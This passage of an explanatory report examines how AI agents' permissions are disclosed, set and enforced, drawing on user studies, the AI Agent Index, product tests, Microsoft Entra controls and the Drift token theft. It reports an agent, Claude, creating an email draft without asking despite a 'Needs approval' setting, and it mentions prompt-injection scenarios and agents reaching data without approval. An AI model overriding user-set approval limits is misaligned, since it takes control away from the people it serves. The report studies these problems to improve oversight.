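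Participants' beliefs about which data the job required seem to have mattered even more. Wu and colleagues asked participants to pick out the necessary data themselves, and a quarter of the permission questions included data that the tool didn't need. Participants shared this data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, but 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. This is a reason to explain in a permission statement which data a job requires, provided the explanation is true.

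Only 3% of participants never overshared. Some of the overshared data was trivial, such as the name of an office chat workspace. Participants were more careful with obviously sensitive data, and withheld their Social Security number in 46% of cases where the tool required it. They also became somewhat warier when the assistant made mistakes. For questions that included unnecessary data, 26% never chose "always share", compared with 17% for questions with only necessary data.

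Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from two parts. One is a language model that reads a person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. The other finds people who made similar decisions and recommends what they chose. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When the system made only its most confident predictions, 94.4% were correct, but they covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

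The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "share" would have been right in 69% of the test decisions, and the predictor was right in only 66.9% when it had no history of a person's decisions. Its advantage came from learning about the individual. With a person's answers to between one and four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The second reason is that the test included only "always" and "never" answers, which made up fewer than half of the answers people gave. It left out the cases in which people wanted to be asked again, and Yan's participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. So the result is evidence that the predictor is often right when people have made up their minds, which is the easier part of the problem.

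Its errors also matter more for some data than for others. The system shared data in 15% of the cases where a person would have refused. But it refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people would have allowed, so an assistant like that would be safe but not much use for shopping.

Wu and colleagues emphasise how consistent people's preferences are. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses their data to test whether language models can imitate individual users, describes the same preferences as highly varied. Both descriptions fit the results, because almost everyone gave the same answer about sharing their music history, but people split nearly evenly on account passwords and employment details. Since agreement was highest for the least important data, a default based on the majority's choice would be least reliable where a mistake could do the most harm.

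### Has anyone tested the statement itself?

Yan's three groups all saw the same descriptions, and Wu and colleagues didn't vary what people knew about the assistant's permissions in general. To learn what a permission statement achieves, researchers would have to give people the same agent with the same powers, show the statement to only some of them, and compare what they did. A few published experiments have come close, but none seems to have done this for an AI agent and measured whether people adopted the agent, changed its settings or supervised it differently.

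In *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, Liu and Malkin (2022) showed 214 people an app store for an imaginary voice assistant that listens all the time. In one version, every app could hear everything. In another, each app received only speech on its own topic, and in a third, only what it needed to work. Participants learned about one version and chose apps for it, then did the same for a second. The table shows how many of the 18 apps they installed on average.

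| | Hears everything | Own topic only | Only what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version seen | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Second version seen | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The description made no detectable difference until people had another version to compare it with. After that, they installed significantly fewer apps for the assistant that shared everything. This fits the experiments with phone apps, in which permissions mattered most when people could compare similar products. Seeing two versions that differed only in privacy may also have shown participants what the researchers were interested in.

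Only 29% of participants opened an app's permissions. Among them, the numbers for the second version ranged from 2.5 to 5.7 apps, while the differences among everyone else weren't statistically significant. People who open permissions probably already care more about privacy, so this doesn't show that reading them changed anyone's mind. Every participant received some description of what the apps could hear, so the experiment tested whether people prefer a less intrusive assistant, not whether telling them about an intrusive one is better than saying nothing.

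In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told 450 people what data a working agent could access, what it could do and when it would ask for approval, then let it chat on their behalf with simulated colleagues or relatives. Some people approved every message, some approved only those a model flagged as sensitive, and some could only watch. People's willingness to use the agent didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements. Since the agent's behaviour changed along with its description, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

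The experiment did show that an accurate description may help little once an agent is at work. In one condition, the agent could use three facts that each person had asked to keep from the others in the chat, and it revealed at least one in every case. Yet 37% of the people in that condition didn't think its messages contained anything sensitive.

Uncertainty about a risk may put people off more than a clear description of it does. In an online shopping experiment with 610 people, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that participants were substantially less likely to use AI personalisation when it carried a privacy risk of unknown size. A good statement of what an agent is permitted to do could therefore make people more willing to use a product by reducing that uncertainty. But the experiment was about leaked data, and the AI took no actions on anyone's behalf.

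In the closest test of supervision, Hossain and colleagues varied only the approval prompt. People approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt gave them more information. They also answered more questions about the requests correctly with fuller prompts (82%, up from 57%). But when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the connected statement.

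Those participants judged a single action with the evidence in front of them. Someone who reads a permission statement while connecting a mailbox must imagine what the agent might do with it over the following months, and may have forgotten the statement by the time the agent does something it covers.

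## What agent vendors publish: the AI Agent Index and a test of five products

In these experiments, researchers wrote the agents' descriptions. People choosing a commercial agent have to rely on what its vendor publishes and on the settings they find once they start using it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the public could learn about 30 agents at the end of 2025. Michael and Roesner tested the permission settings of five products in May and June 2026.

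### How the researchers compiled the Index

The Index covers 30 general-purpose agents that customers can use without programming, and that are widely known or come from major developers. Twelve are chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which companies use to set up agents for their own work. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, including its price and the actions that need a user's approval, for a total of 1,350 entries.

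The AI Agent Index draws only on public sources, such as documentation, demos and, where the researchers could open an account, the product's own interface. The researchers ran no experiments, so the Index mostly describes declared actions, not effective ones. "None found" means that they found no public information. An agent with that entry under "sandboxing" may still run in a sandbox that its vendor hasn't documented.

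On 12 December 2025, the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% replied at all, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The deadline came just after the holidays, so a company's silence doesn't show that it agreed with its entry. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition covering 67 systems, had a 36% response rate. Staufer and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the academic groups in that edition, which often replied.

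### What the entries say about actions

The table shows the results for the fields closest to permissions.

| Field | All 30 agents | By type of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Four edit files and run terminal commands | All five browser agents click, type and navigate; eight of 13 enterprise platforms work through customer databases and update records |
| Approval | Three ask before sensitive operations such as file edits; four ask only before high-risk steps such as payments | Two of five browser agents don't involve the user during a task; on six of 13 enterprise platforms, agents can run with no human involvement |
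| Monitoring | Ten show a detailed record of actions; six show only summarised reasoning | For many enterprise platforms, public sources don't show whether customers can monitor individual runs |
| Stopping | 20 document a way to pause or stop; four run autonomously with no documented way | Three of those four are enterprise platforms |
| Sandboxing | Nine document a sandbox or virtual machine | Mostly coding tools and browser agents; seven of 13 enterprise platforms describe optional safeguards but no sandbox |

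These counts include only documented features, so the true numbers could be higher. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval controls more common in a different sample of 21 products in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while running, 16 let users configure the agent's scope, and 14 let them specify a policy.

The entries are also short, averaging 14 words per completed field. That is enough to say that an agent edits files, but rarely to specify which files it can delete or whether it asks first.

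The Index's headline figure, publicised in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, is that researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields. Each agent has eight of these fields, but only two, guardrails and sandboxing, concern limits on its actions. The others cover the risks the vendor evaluated, its safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Information was missing from 44% of the safety fields for chat products, 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise platforms.

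One of the eight fields, incidents, can be empty because the researchers found none. This is the case for ChatGPT Agent, which has information in the other seven. The researchers describe Claude Code as the only agent with information in all eight, so they seem to have counted ChatGPT Agent's lack of incidents as missing information.

Outside the safety category, only 92 of 1,110 fields (8%) had no information. So vendors publish much more about what their agents do than about how they tested them, though a customer may still learn very little from a completed field.

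### The entry for Comet

Comet is a web browser with an agent that can operate it. Perplexity advertises it for tasks such as managing inboxes, ordering groceries and keeping on top of finances. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists its possible actions as "Actions in the browser", which is accurate but, like "Runs commands", very broad. Once someone has signed in to their email and bank, a browser agent may be able to do most of what they can do on those sites.

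The description may also have been incomplete. Under known incidents, the same entry cites reports of a hidden interface through which Comet could run commands on the computer, outside the browser. If those reports were right, Comet had an undisclosed ability that a reader who looked only at the field for actions would have missed.

The approval field in Comet's entry is marked "Not applicable", with a note that the researchers never saw Comet ask for approval. But AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) describes a November update that made Comet ask before clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* reports the same change. The update came before the Index's cutoff of 31 December, so the entry appears to have been out of date from the start.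 Perplexity could have corrected it during the review, and can still do so through a form.

The update changed less than it might seem, because the user's answer lasts for the rest of the task and one approval could cover a long series of clicks. According to the entry, users can stop Comet at any time, while Staufer and colleagues say that users can't easily intervene until it finishes. These can both be true, since stopping an agent is easier than correcting it halfway through a job.

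### Five products in use

Michael and Roesner set up each product in a clean environment with a new account and looked through its menus. They granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder on the computer. Then they gave the agent tasks under each available setting, revoked its access and checked whether the agent had lost it. The products included Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for working with files, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a browser on OpenAI's computers.

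| Product | What users could set | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, including deletion | Users couldn't revoke access within the app |
| ChatGPT chat mode | Approve or deny each action | It asked every time, with no way to approve in advance |
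| ChatGPT agent mode | No permissions for the remote browser | It used Gmail without the permission that chat mode needed |
| Codex | Automated review on or off, for the whole session | Users could turn review off at any time, but not for one tool |

According to the setting, Claude would ask before creating a draft, but the browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as not needing approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Michael and Roesner conclude that a model was reviewing actions without telling the user. They couldn't inspect the software to confirm this, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but they reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users who wanted to be asked had no other setting to choose, since they could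 otherwise only allow drafts always or block them, although creating a draft does little harm and someone who has just asked for one may not want another prompt.

Claude Cowork's permission prompt included a misleading warning, which suggested that the agent's permission to delete files would end when the user began a new task. New sessions did start without the permission, but reopened sessions still had it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could remove the access permanently only through the operating system, if it allowed that, or by uninstalling the app.

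ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, but OpenAI's help page describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a mode that required the user to watch the agent on certain sites. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry also mentions approval for purchases. OpenAI decided when these controls applied, and users couldn't add to them, for example by requiring approval before the agent opened their mailbox. The help page also says that users had to sign in to websites themselves and that these logins lasted between sessions. So a user who signed in to their email once to let the agent find a restaurant booking could leave the mailbox open to it in later tasks.

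The appendix to Michael and Roesner's paper doesn't always match the text. Its table puts Claude Cowork in two categories that the paper treats as mutually exclusive: no enforcement apart from the agent's own compliance, and enforcement by asking the user. The table also omits an automated safety check in ChatGPT that, according to the text, blocked an email worded like an attack. These problems affect how the paper classifies the products, but not what the researchers saw them do. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested only a few tasks in each product, so they could find broken settings but not measure how often settings fail.

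They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers. Twelve try to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 use formally defined rules, and 12 enforce permissions without relying on a model's judgement. None fully combines all three. Five don't let users set rules and instead predict what to allow from the user's request or other context. The vendor of such a system could publish an upper limit on what the agent might do, but not a fixed list of what the system will allow for a given task.

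The commercial products were better than most of the 21 proposals at letting users change or revoke a permission later. Only six of the proposals clearly allowed this.

### OpenAI's products changed within months

OpenAI has since retired agent mode. Its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a successor with the kind of setting that Michael and Roesner couldn't find. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new website. Users can instead have it review addresses itself and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. They can also allow or block individual sites. Approval to visit a site is separate from approval for consequential actions there.

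Chat mode has changed too. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* lists four possible settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and, for some apps, allow everything. Users no longer have to approve every action, but OpenAI decides which actions count as "low-risk", so people who choose that setting need to know what it includes.

OpenAI's old help page, *ChatGPT agent*, is out of date in places. It opens by saying the agent is no longer available, but further down it says agent mode is "currently available" on several paid plans. It also says the agent's app requests don't appear in the company's compliance logs, whereas the connected-apps page says all app calls do. The old page's statement about logs probably describes the retired product, but an employer checking what OpenAI records could easily rely on the wrong page.

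### Why vendors might publish so little

The Index doesn't explain why vendors leave so much out, and its researchers kept their correspondence with the companies confidential. Some vendors may answer a large buyer's security questionnaire without publishing the answers.

One possible reason is that disclosure helps attackers. Staufer and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, because a list of missing safeguards could lead attackers to vulnerable products. They reply that they used only public information about major products and revealed no new flaws, and that the benefits for governance and customers outweigh the risk.

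That reply covers the Index, but a vendor would be publishing information that wasn't public before. Attackers would still learn little from a list of actions, because they can open an account and try the product, and the vendor already advertises that the agent reads email and buys groceries. Details of an unfixed flaw, or of exactly what triggers a monitoring system, would be much more useful to them, and a vendor can leave those out. At least 18 of the 30 agents already have programmes through which outsiders can report flaws. Anthropic has already accepted the risk of disclosing more than a list of tools by publishing its automated-review policy for Claude Code.

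Rapid change is a better excuse. Both studies list it as a limitation. The Index's entry for Claude Code, for example, says that users must approve commands and file edits, but Anthropic made automated review the default a few months later. An outdated statement can be worse than none if someone relies on it when deciding which accounts to connect. But the vendor knows about a change before anyone else, and could date its statement and update it with each release. Customers also need the information more when a product changes often, because they can't rely on what they learned at setup.

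### One product, many installations

Vendors could also say that an agent's powers depend on how each customer sets it up. Staufer and colleagues make this point about enterprise platforms, where the vendor can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model's behaviour. Their example is HubSpot Breeze, a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. By default, its agents need approval for their actions, but a customer can set an agent to start automatically when data changes, and it may then work in the background without asking anyone.

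This is a good reason not to present one list as complete, but vendors can still state the most a product can do, its default settings and which limits a customer can remove. The Index similarly described the most capable agent that customers could readily set up on each platform, along with its defaults.

A description of an installation lists the effective permissions of one customer's agent. Shane Mac could not have learned from a product page that his finance agent could post in his company's Slack. Grok Bot could have shown him this on a screen, because the software held the list of accounts he had connected. An installation's list should usually stay private, because the objection about attackers is much stronger here. A fraudster could use the list to find a company that lets its agent pay invoices without approval.

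The vendor's software might still lack some information about what the agent can do. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the permission settings don't change what the connected service allows, and the available options depend on the account, the app and the employer's policy. If reading mail is the only action a user lets ChatGPT take without asking, the connection to the mail service may still carry permission to send. A complete list would show both the ChatGPT setting and the permissions granted at the mail service, because those permissions determine what the agent could do if the setting failed.

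## What administrators see: application consent and agent inventories in Microsoft 365

When an employee connects an agent to a work mailbox, the agent gets access to the employer's data. Microsoft 365, the package of mail, file storage and chat that many companies use, records this permission in Microsoft Entra, which manages sign-ins and access. An administrator can therefore look up an agent's permissions even if its vendor has published nothing.

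### From the consent screen to the record

When an employee first signs in to an agent, Entra checks whether anyone has already approved the permissions it requests. If nobody has, the employee sees a consent screen. Seattle University's *Requesting Application Consent in Microsoft Azure* explains this screen to the university's users. The screen shows the app's name, its publisher, whether the publisher is verified, and a list of permissions such as "Send emails on your behalf". The only buttons are "Accept" and "Cancel", so employees must grant all the permissions or none, as users did in the old Android Market.

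The permissions are scopes, and some are fairly narrow. According to Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, an app that only needs to list someone's chats can request "Chat.ReadBasic", while "Chat.Read" also lets it read the messages. Reading and sending mail also require separate scopes. But the agent's developer chooses which scopes to request, and can ask for more than the job needs.

Once someone accepts, Entra stores the grant and writes the approved scopes into each access token, which the agent sends with its requests. The mail or file service checks the token and refuses any request outside its scopes. The services therefore enforce the list on the consent screen, while nobody enforces the privacy labels in app stores.

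Administrators can later review the grant on the application's permissions page in the Entra portal. Tenable's *Dangerous Application Permissions Affecting Data* advises them to remove any permissions that seem illegitimate. The page doesn't cover everything, and Microsoft tells administrators to watch for other systems that can give an app access to sensitive information, including separate permission systems for mail and for Teams, its chat service.

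Many employees never see a consent screen. Push Security, a security company, explains that an administrator can consent for the whole organisation, so nobody else has to. The owner of a service can also approve an app in advance.

### Who can approve an agent

Administrators decide whether employees may approve apps themselves, and under what conditions. Microsoft has been tightening the default policy. In August 2025 it began requiring an administrator's approval for four permissions to read or edit files and sites, and by late November it had added 20 more for mail, calendars, chats and meetings, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. In 2026 Microsoft added another eight for contacts, people and tasks.

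The new default mostly affects new connections. Apps that already had consent kept working, as AdminDroid notes, and needed an administrator's approval only if they requested more permissions. An agent that an employee connected to a mailbox in summer 2025 could still be reading it, even if no administrator ever considered the request. The change also didn't affect organisations that had chosen their own consent policy.

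Another weakness is that scopes other developers define for their own applications don't require an administrator's approval, because Microsoft doesn't treat them as high-privilege. If a company built a payment system with a scope called "approve invoices", an employee might be able to grant that scope to an agent but would need an administrator's approval to let the agent read a calendar. The company itself would have to notice this and restrict the scope.

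An employee who can't approve an agent can send a request from the consent screen. The request joins a queue in the Entra portal, and the employee gets an email once an administrator has answered. For agents, Microsoft (2025) added a "Permissions" tab to the Microsoft 365 admin center, which lists all the permissions an agent requires, with a risk level for each. A Global Administrator, who has the highest level of access, grants the permissions there. An AI Administrator, who has less access, can then deploy the agent, so the person who deploys it might not be the one who assessed its risks.

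### One mailbox or 5,000

The same scope can give an agent very different amounts of access, depending on whether it acts for a signed-in user or on its own. With delegated access, the agent acts for the user and can do only what both its scopes and the user's own rights allow. With application access, it acts under its own identity and can do everything its scopes allow, because no user's rights limit it.

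In Microsoft's example of delegated access, a user called Alice tries to open a file through an app. If the file is in Alice's storage and the app has the scope "Files.Read", the app can open it. If the file is in somebody else's storage, the app can't open it even with that scope, because Alice has no right to read it. If the app lacks the scope, it can't open even Alice's own files.

Now suppose a company has 5,000 employees with one mailbox each, and somebody approves the permission "Mail.Read" for an agent.

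| How the agent gets "Mail.Read" | Mailboxes it can read |
|---|---|
| Delegated access for one employee | 1 |
| Delegated access for everyone, and 300 employees sign in | 300, each through its owner's login |
| Application access | 5,000 |
| Application access, restricted to a sales team of 12 | 12 |

The permission in the third row lets the agent read the mail of people who have never heard of it. Only an administrator can approve this permission. One who reads the name "Mail.Read" but misses the word "application" next to it will underestimate how many mailboxes the agent can read by a factor of 5,000.

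An administrator sets the restriction in the last row separately in Exchange (Microsoft's mail system), so a colleague who checks only the consent records in Entra may misjudge which mailboxes the agent can access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* (2026) warns that without the restriction, an app with application permission to edit mail can change items in any mailbox.

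Delegated access is usually much safer, but the user's rights are a loose limit because most people can open far more than any one task requires. An agent that schedules a finance director's meetings might be able to read every message the director has received. The overlap rule would not have stopped Shane Mac's agent, since Mac himself was allowed to post in his company's Slack.

Companies also have a reason to give agents application access, the broader kind. Microsoft recommends it for automation that has to run with nobody signed in, and describes delegated access as usually a poor choice for that work. A company that wants an agent to sort support requests overnight may therefore give it more access than it gives to agents that people watch more closely.

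### An inventory of agents

Before administrators can review an agent's permissions, they have to know it exists. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that few organisations understood how many agents they had. Its remedy is Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent its own identity so that administrators can distinguish the agent from the person it works for in records. Each agent also needs a human sponsor, and Microsoft offers automatic notices when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs.

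The inventory is now in a product called Agent 365. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents there between its launch in May 2026 and November. An entry for an agent from a connected platform shows what the agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, administrators can also see what people asked the agent to do, what it did, which tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. Microsoft is extending the identities to agents built with products from Salesforce, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and expects to finish in December 2026.

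Such an entry would provide several details that the *2025 AI Agent Index* couldn't find in public sources, and it describes one company's agents rather than a product in general. But the 50 million registrations are weak evidence that anybody reads the entries, because many of them are automatic. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that every new agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent builder, gets an identity and that customers can't opt out.

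An agent can also have access beyond its own permissions. Entra creates agent identities from templates called blueprints, and an agent can inherit permissions from its blueprint. Semperis, another security company, points out that Microsoft counts these inherited permissions among the agent's effective ones. It adds that older Copilot Studio agents appear in Entra as ordinary applications, so an administrator who looks only for the new agent identities will miss them.

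### Granted, used and unnecessary permissions

An administrator who wants to reduce an agent's access needs to know which permissions it has, which it has used and which it could lose without harm. Microsoft's products cover all three, but in different places.

The "Permissions" tab and the consent records cover the first. For the second, Microsoft's Defender security software can record which permissions an app has not used. Maester's *Privileged API permissions on service principals should not remain unused*, which describes an automated check that uses these records, notes that administrators must first turn on a feature called app governance. An unused permission is a good candidate for removal, but it may still be necessary, as with the assistant that creates one calendar event a quarter.

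Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions in October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), and a preview appeared in Entra in November. Under the design, an agent starts with little or no authority and receives permissions for one approved task, only while the task lasts. It can never receive authority that its user lacks. An agent that checks an expense claim, for example, could read the claim but not approve the payment.

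*How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) describes a trial of the preview on the first day of Microsoft's November conference. Administrators choose a catalogue of resources and can switch on "permission remediation", which Microsoft describes as detecting and fixing excessive permissions. A detections page then lists the affected identities, the type of risk, the resources and whether anyone has fixed the problem. Bradley doesn't mention a column for the permissions an agent has used, so an administrator might have to look those up in Defender before deciding whether a suggested reduction in permissions is safe.

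Bradley also found that the preview didn't support many resource types and that it showed "Unable to check" for some apps. An empty detections page could therefore mean that the agents have no excessive permissions, or that the software never examined them. Bradley expects hardly anyone to adopt the feature in its present state, partly because it probably requires an expensive licence.

Unlike ordinary permission lists, the preview lets administrators name two roles that no agent may hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. But the form has space for only one resource per rule, so a rule seems unable to forbid a combination across two systems, such as reading a bank account and posting in Slack.

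### Access that changes during a task

The October announcement also described controls that would tighten an agent's access while it works. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains how they work together. Dynamic Agent Risk continually assesses the agent, using signals from its own activity and from the company's devices, data and networks. Based on that assessment, Dynamic Conditional Access can remove the agent's permission to change data while still letting it read, require a person to approve an important action, or, at the highest risk, isolate or stop the agent. Dynamic Agent Risk entered preview in November.

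Suppose the imaginary office assistant opens an email containing an attacker's instructions and then starts looking through files unrelated to its task. The company could make the assistant read-only until someone has investigated. That is less disruptive than shutting it down, and it doesn't affect the employee's own access. But if the restriction only stops the assistant from editing files, and it can still send email, it could leak everything it finds.

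These controls strengthen the old objection that permission statements go out of date. An agent's permissions may now shrink in the middle of a job, and they can also grow over weeks. Staykov's *Your Agent Is Becoming the Crown Jewel* describes a hypothetical agent, Aria, that starts with two delegated permissions and requests more as people give it new work. After about three months it is working in the company's document store, service desk and finance system, none of which its creators declared in advance. What a given permission allows can also change. After 31 December 2026, "Mail.ReadWrite" will no longer let apps alter certain sensitive properties of messages that aren't drafts, so a 2025 description of that permission will overstate what it allows.

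The objection is strong against a printed list of what a particular agent can do, but much weaker against a list that software generates from current records each time someone opens it, as an administrator's console can. A vendor can't offer such a list on a public web page, but it can publish an upper limit. With Dynamic Permissions, for example, the user's own rights remain an upper limit however often the agent's permissions change.

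To investigate an incident, an administrator needs records of past permissions as well as current ones. If an agent leaked a file last Tuesday, the administrator needs to know what it could access that day. This is harder to reconstruct when a system changes permissions for every task, unless it also keeps the old permissions on record.

### Agents and actions outside the console

Entra can list only the permissions that somebody has granted through it. If an employee downloads a customer list and uploads it to an agent on a personal account, the agent needs no permission from the employer's systems, so the upload won't appear in the consent records. Blocking consent may encourage this, since employees who can't connect an agent through Entra still have work to finish.

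A coding agent on an employee's own computer may use the files and logins already there, so its requests can look like the employee's. Microsoft is adding 35 types of local agent to those it can discover, bringing the total to 60, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Discovery depends on observed activity, so an installed agent that nobody has used yet may not appear.

Shared credentials cause trouble even when the administrator knows about the connection, because agents that use one login have the same permissions and appear under the same name in the mail service's records. If Mac's company had checked Slack's list of connected apps, it might have found Grok Bot, but the list wouldn't have shown that an agent for Mac's personal finances could post.

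Administrators also cannot see what happens to data after it passes through a connector. Entra can record that an agent's connector has permission to read mail, but the messages then go to the vendor's servers. From there they may reach other tools, other agents or another company, none of which needs a permission from Microsoft. To learn where the messages go, the administrator again depends on what the vendor declares.

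### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies that used Drift had given it access to their customer and sales records in Salesforce. Anyone who held the tokens for this access could make the same requests as Drift, without a password or a second login step.

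Google's threat analysts reported that between 8 and 18 August the attackers exported large amounts of data, including customer records and the text of support cases, from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift's email feature. On 20 August, Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, revoked the tokens.

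A permission list could not have prevented the theft. The attackers took the tokens from the vendor, and their requests stayed within permissions that customers had knowingly granted, so even an accurate list would have looked the same before and after the attack began.

It could still have reduced the damage. A company that reviewed its connections might have found that it no longer used Drift and revoked the access, or that a website chat agent didn't need to read old support cases. During the attack, a list of everything connected to Drift would have helped a company cut it all off at once, including the email connection, which was easy to forget because most of the attention was on Salesforce. But someone would have had to act on the list, and they would not have learned from the permission "read support cases" that customers had pasted passwords into those cases.

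The theft also exposes a weakness in the 300-mailbox row of the table above. Each delegated login reaches only its owner's mail, but an attacker who steals all 300 tokens from the vendor that stores them gets 300 mailboxes. The same vendor may hold tokens for hundreds of other companies, and no customer's console can show how much access the vendor holds in total. Limits on a token's lifetime or on where it can be used would help more than a better description of its scopes.

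### What decision-makers report

A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that many organisations have given agents authority faster than they have learned to monitor them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. Respondents could say yes if they had automated just one such decision, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% let agents do everything unsupervised. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking.

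In the survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The second question is more useful because someone investigating a leak needs to find the particular action. Even the 49% may be too high, because respondents were judging their own controls and nobody tested whether they could produce the records.

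The survey also asked which controls organisations mainly rely on for AI. Only about a quarter of respondents picked an explicit definition of the agent's permissions, the lowest share for any option, while instructions and constraints built into the AI were near the top. Respondents could pick only two, so the others may well have permission rules that they consider less important. Another explanation, from Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, is that organisations find it hard to say in advance what a new agent should be able to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

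Illumio probably sponsored the survey, since Nandakumara interprets the results throughout Zorz's article. The company sells software that limits which systems can reach each other, so it benefits if customers decide to enforce permissions from outside the agent. For the same reason, some caution is due about the finding that three in four organisations reported at least one AI-related security issue "or warning sign". That phrase could cover anything from a stolen database to an odd log entry. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without approval, and similar shares said one had accessed data it shouldn't have or started an unapproved action.

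The survey relied on decision-makers' answers about their organisations and included no observation of anyone approving an agent. The experiments with phone users and programmers are a poor substitute, because an administrator has more training than most phone users, can take a day over a request, and won't lose a feature by refusing it. But the colleague who wants the agent will complain about a refusal, while a mistaken approval may go unnoticed for years. Microsoft hopes that showing a risk level beside each permission will lead to better-informed decisions. It could test this with the method Anthropic used on programmers. Microsoft would add an agent that requests application access to all mail, but needs only one mailbox, to the queues of administrators who have agreed to take part, and count how many approve it.

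## What buyers and regulators ask vendors to state

Microsoft's consoles can show administrators what an agent may do once someone has connected it. By then the company has usually signed a contract, and employees expect to use the product. Before buying, the company has only what the vendor publishes, which is often very little, and what the vendor will say when asked.

### Seven decisions before a purchase

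A buyer needs information only if it could change a decision, so the table starts from the decisions a company has to make about an agent.

| Decision | What the vendor needs to state |
|---|---|
| Whether to allow the product at all | Every action it can take at its most capable setting |
| Which accounts to connect, and under whose login | The accounts and scopes that each action needs |
| What to disable on the first day | Which actions the customer can switch off, and what enforces the switch |
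| How much supervision to pay for | Which actions wait for a person by default |
| When to review the product again | How and when the vendor announces new tools and changed defaults |
| Whether the company could investigate a mistake | What the logs record, and for how long |
| Which other companies it has to trust | Subcontractors that receive data or carry out actions |

The answer to the first question has to cover more than the default set-up, because an employee may later turn on something the buyer never considered. The second question matters because the same feature can need very different access. For example, the imaginary office assistant could draft replies with a login for one mailbox or with application access to every mailbox. A switch that removes a scope at the mail service is also better than one that only hides a tool from the model.

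If an agent's default settings require 50 employees to each answer 20 approval prompts a day, at 20 seconds per prompt, the company pays for about five and a half hours of approvals a day. The prompts might not provide much protection, judging by Anthropic's test with planted commands. A buyer who knows which actions trigger a prompt can ask for fewer prompts, or disable the riskiest actions instead.

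A company that assessed Claude Code in July 2026 needed to know that Claude Code's approval default changed in August. Logs should include what an agent does when no one is prompting it, since Grok Bot's background requests didn't appear in its chat history. The companies that lost data through Drift had to trust the vendor with their access tokens, regardless of their own settings.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire

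Large buyers often send vendors a standard security questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released a new version of its AI questionnaire in June 2026. The questionnaire is part of a package of 247 controls and 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Organisations can use it to assess themselves or their vendors.

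The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) tests whether an organisation complies with each control. A vendor can answer its sample question, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", with one word. The questionnaire also has a section for justification and evidence, where a vendor could attach a list of its agent's actions.

Two of the controls set out in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) bear directly on permissions. AIS-11 reads in full: "Establish security boundaries for agents." IAM-18 is more specific: "Restrict agents' access to the tools and plugins necessary for the activity". Both require an organisation to set limits, but a vendor could comply with both without telling customers what the limits are.

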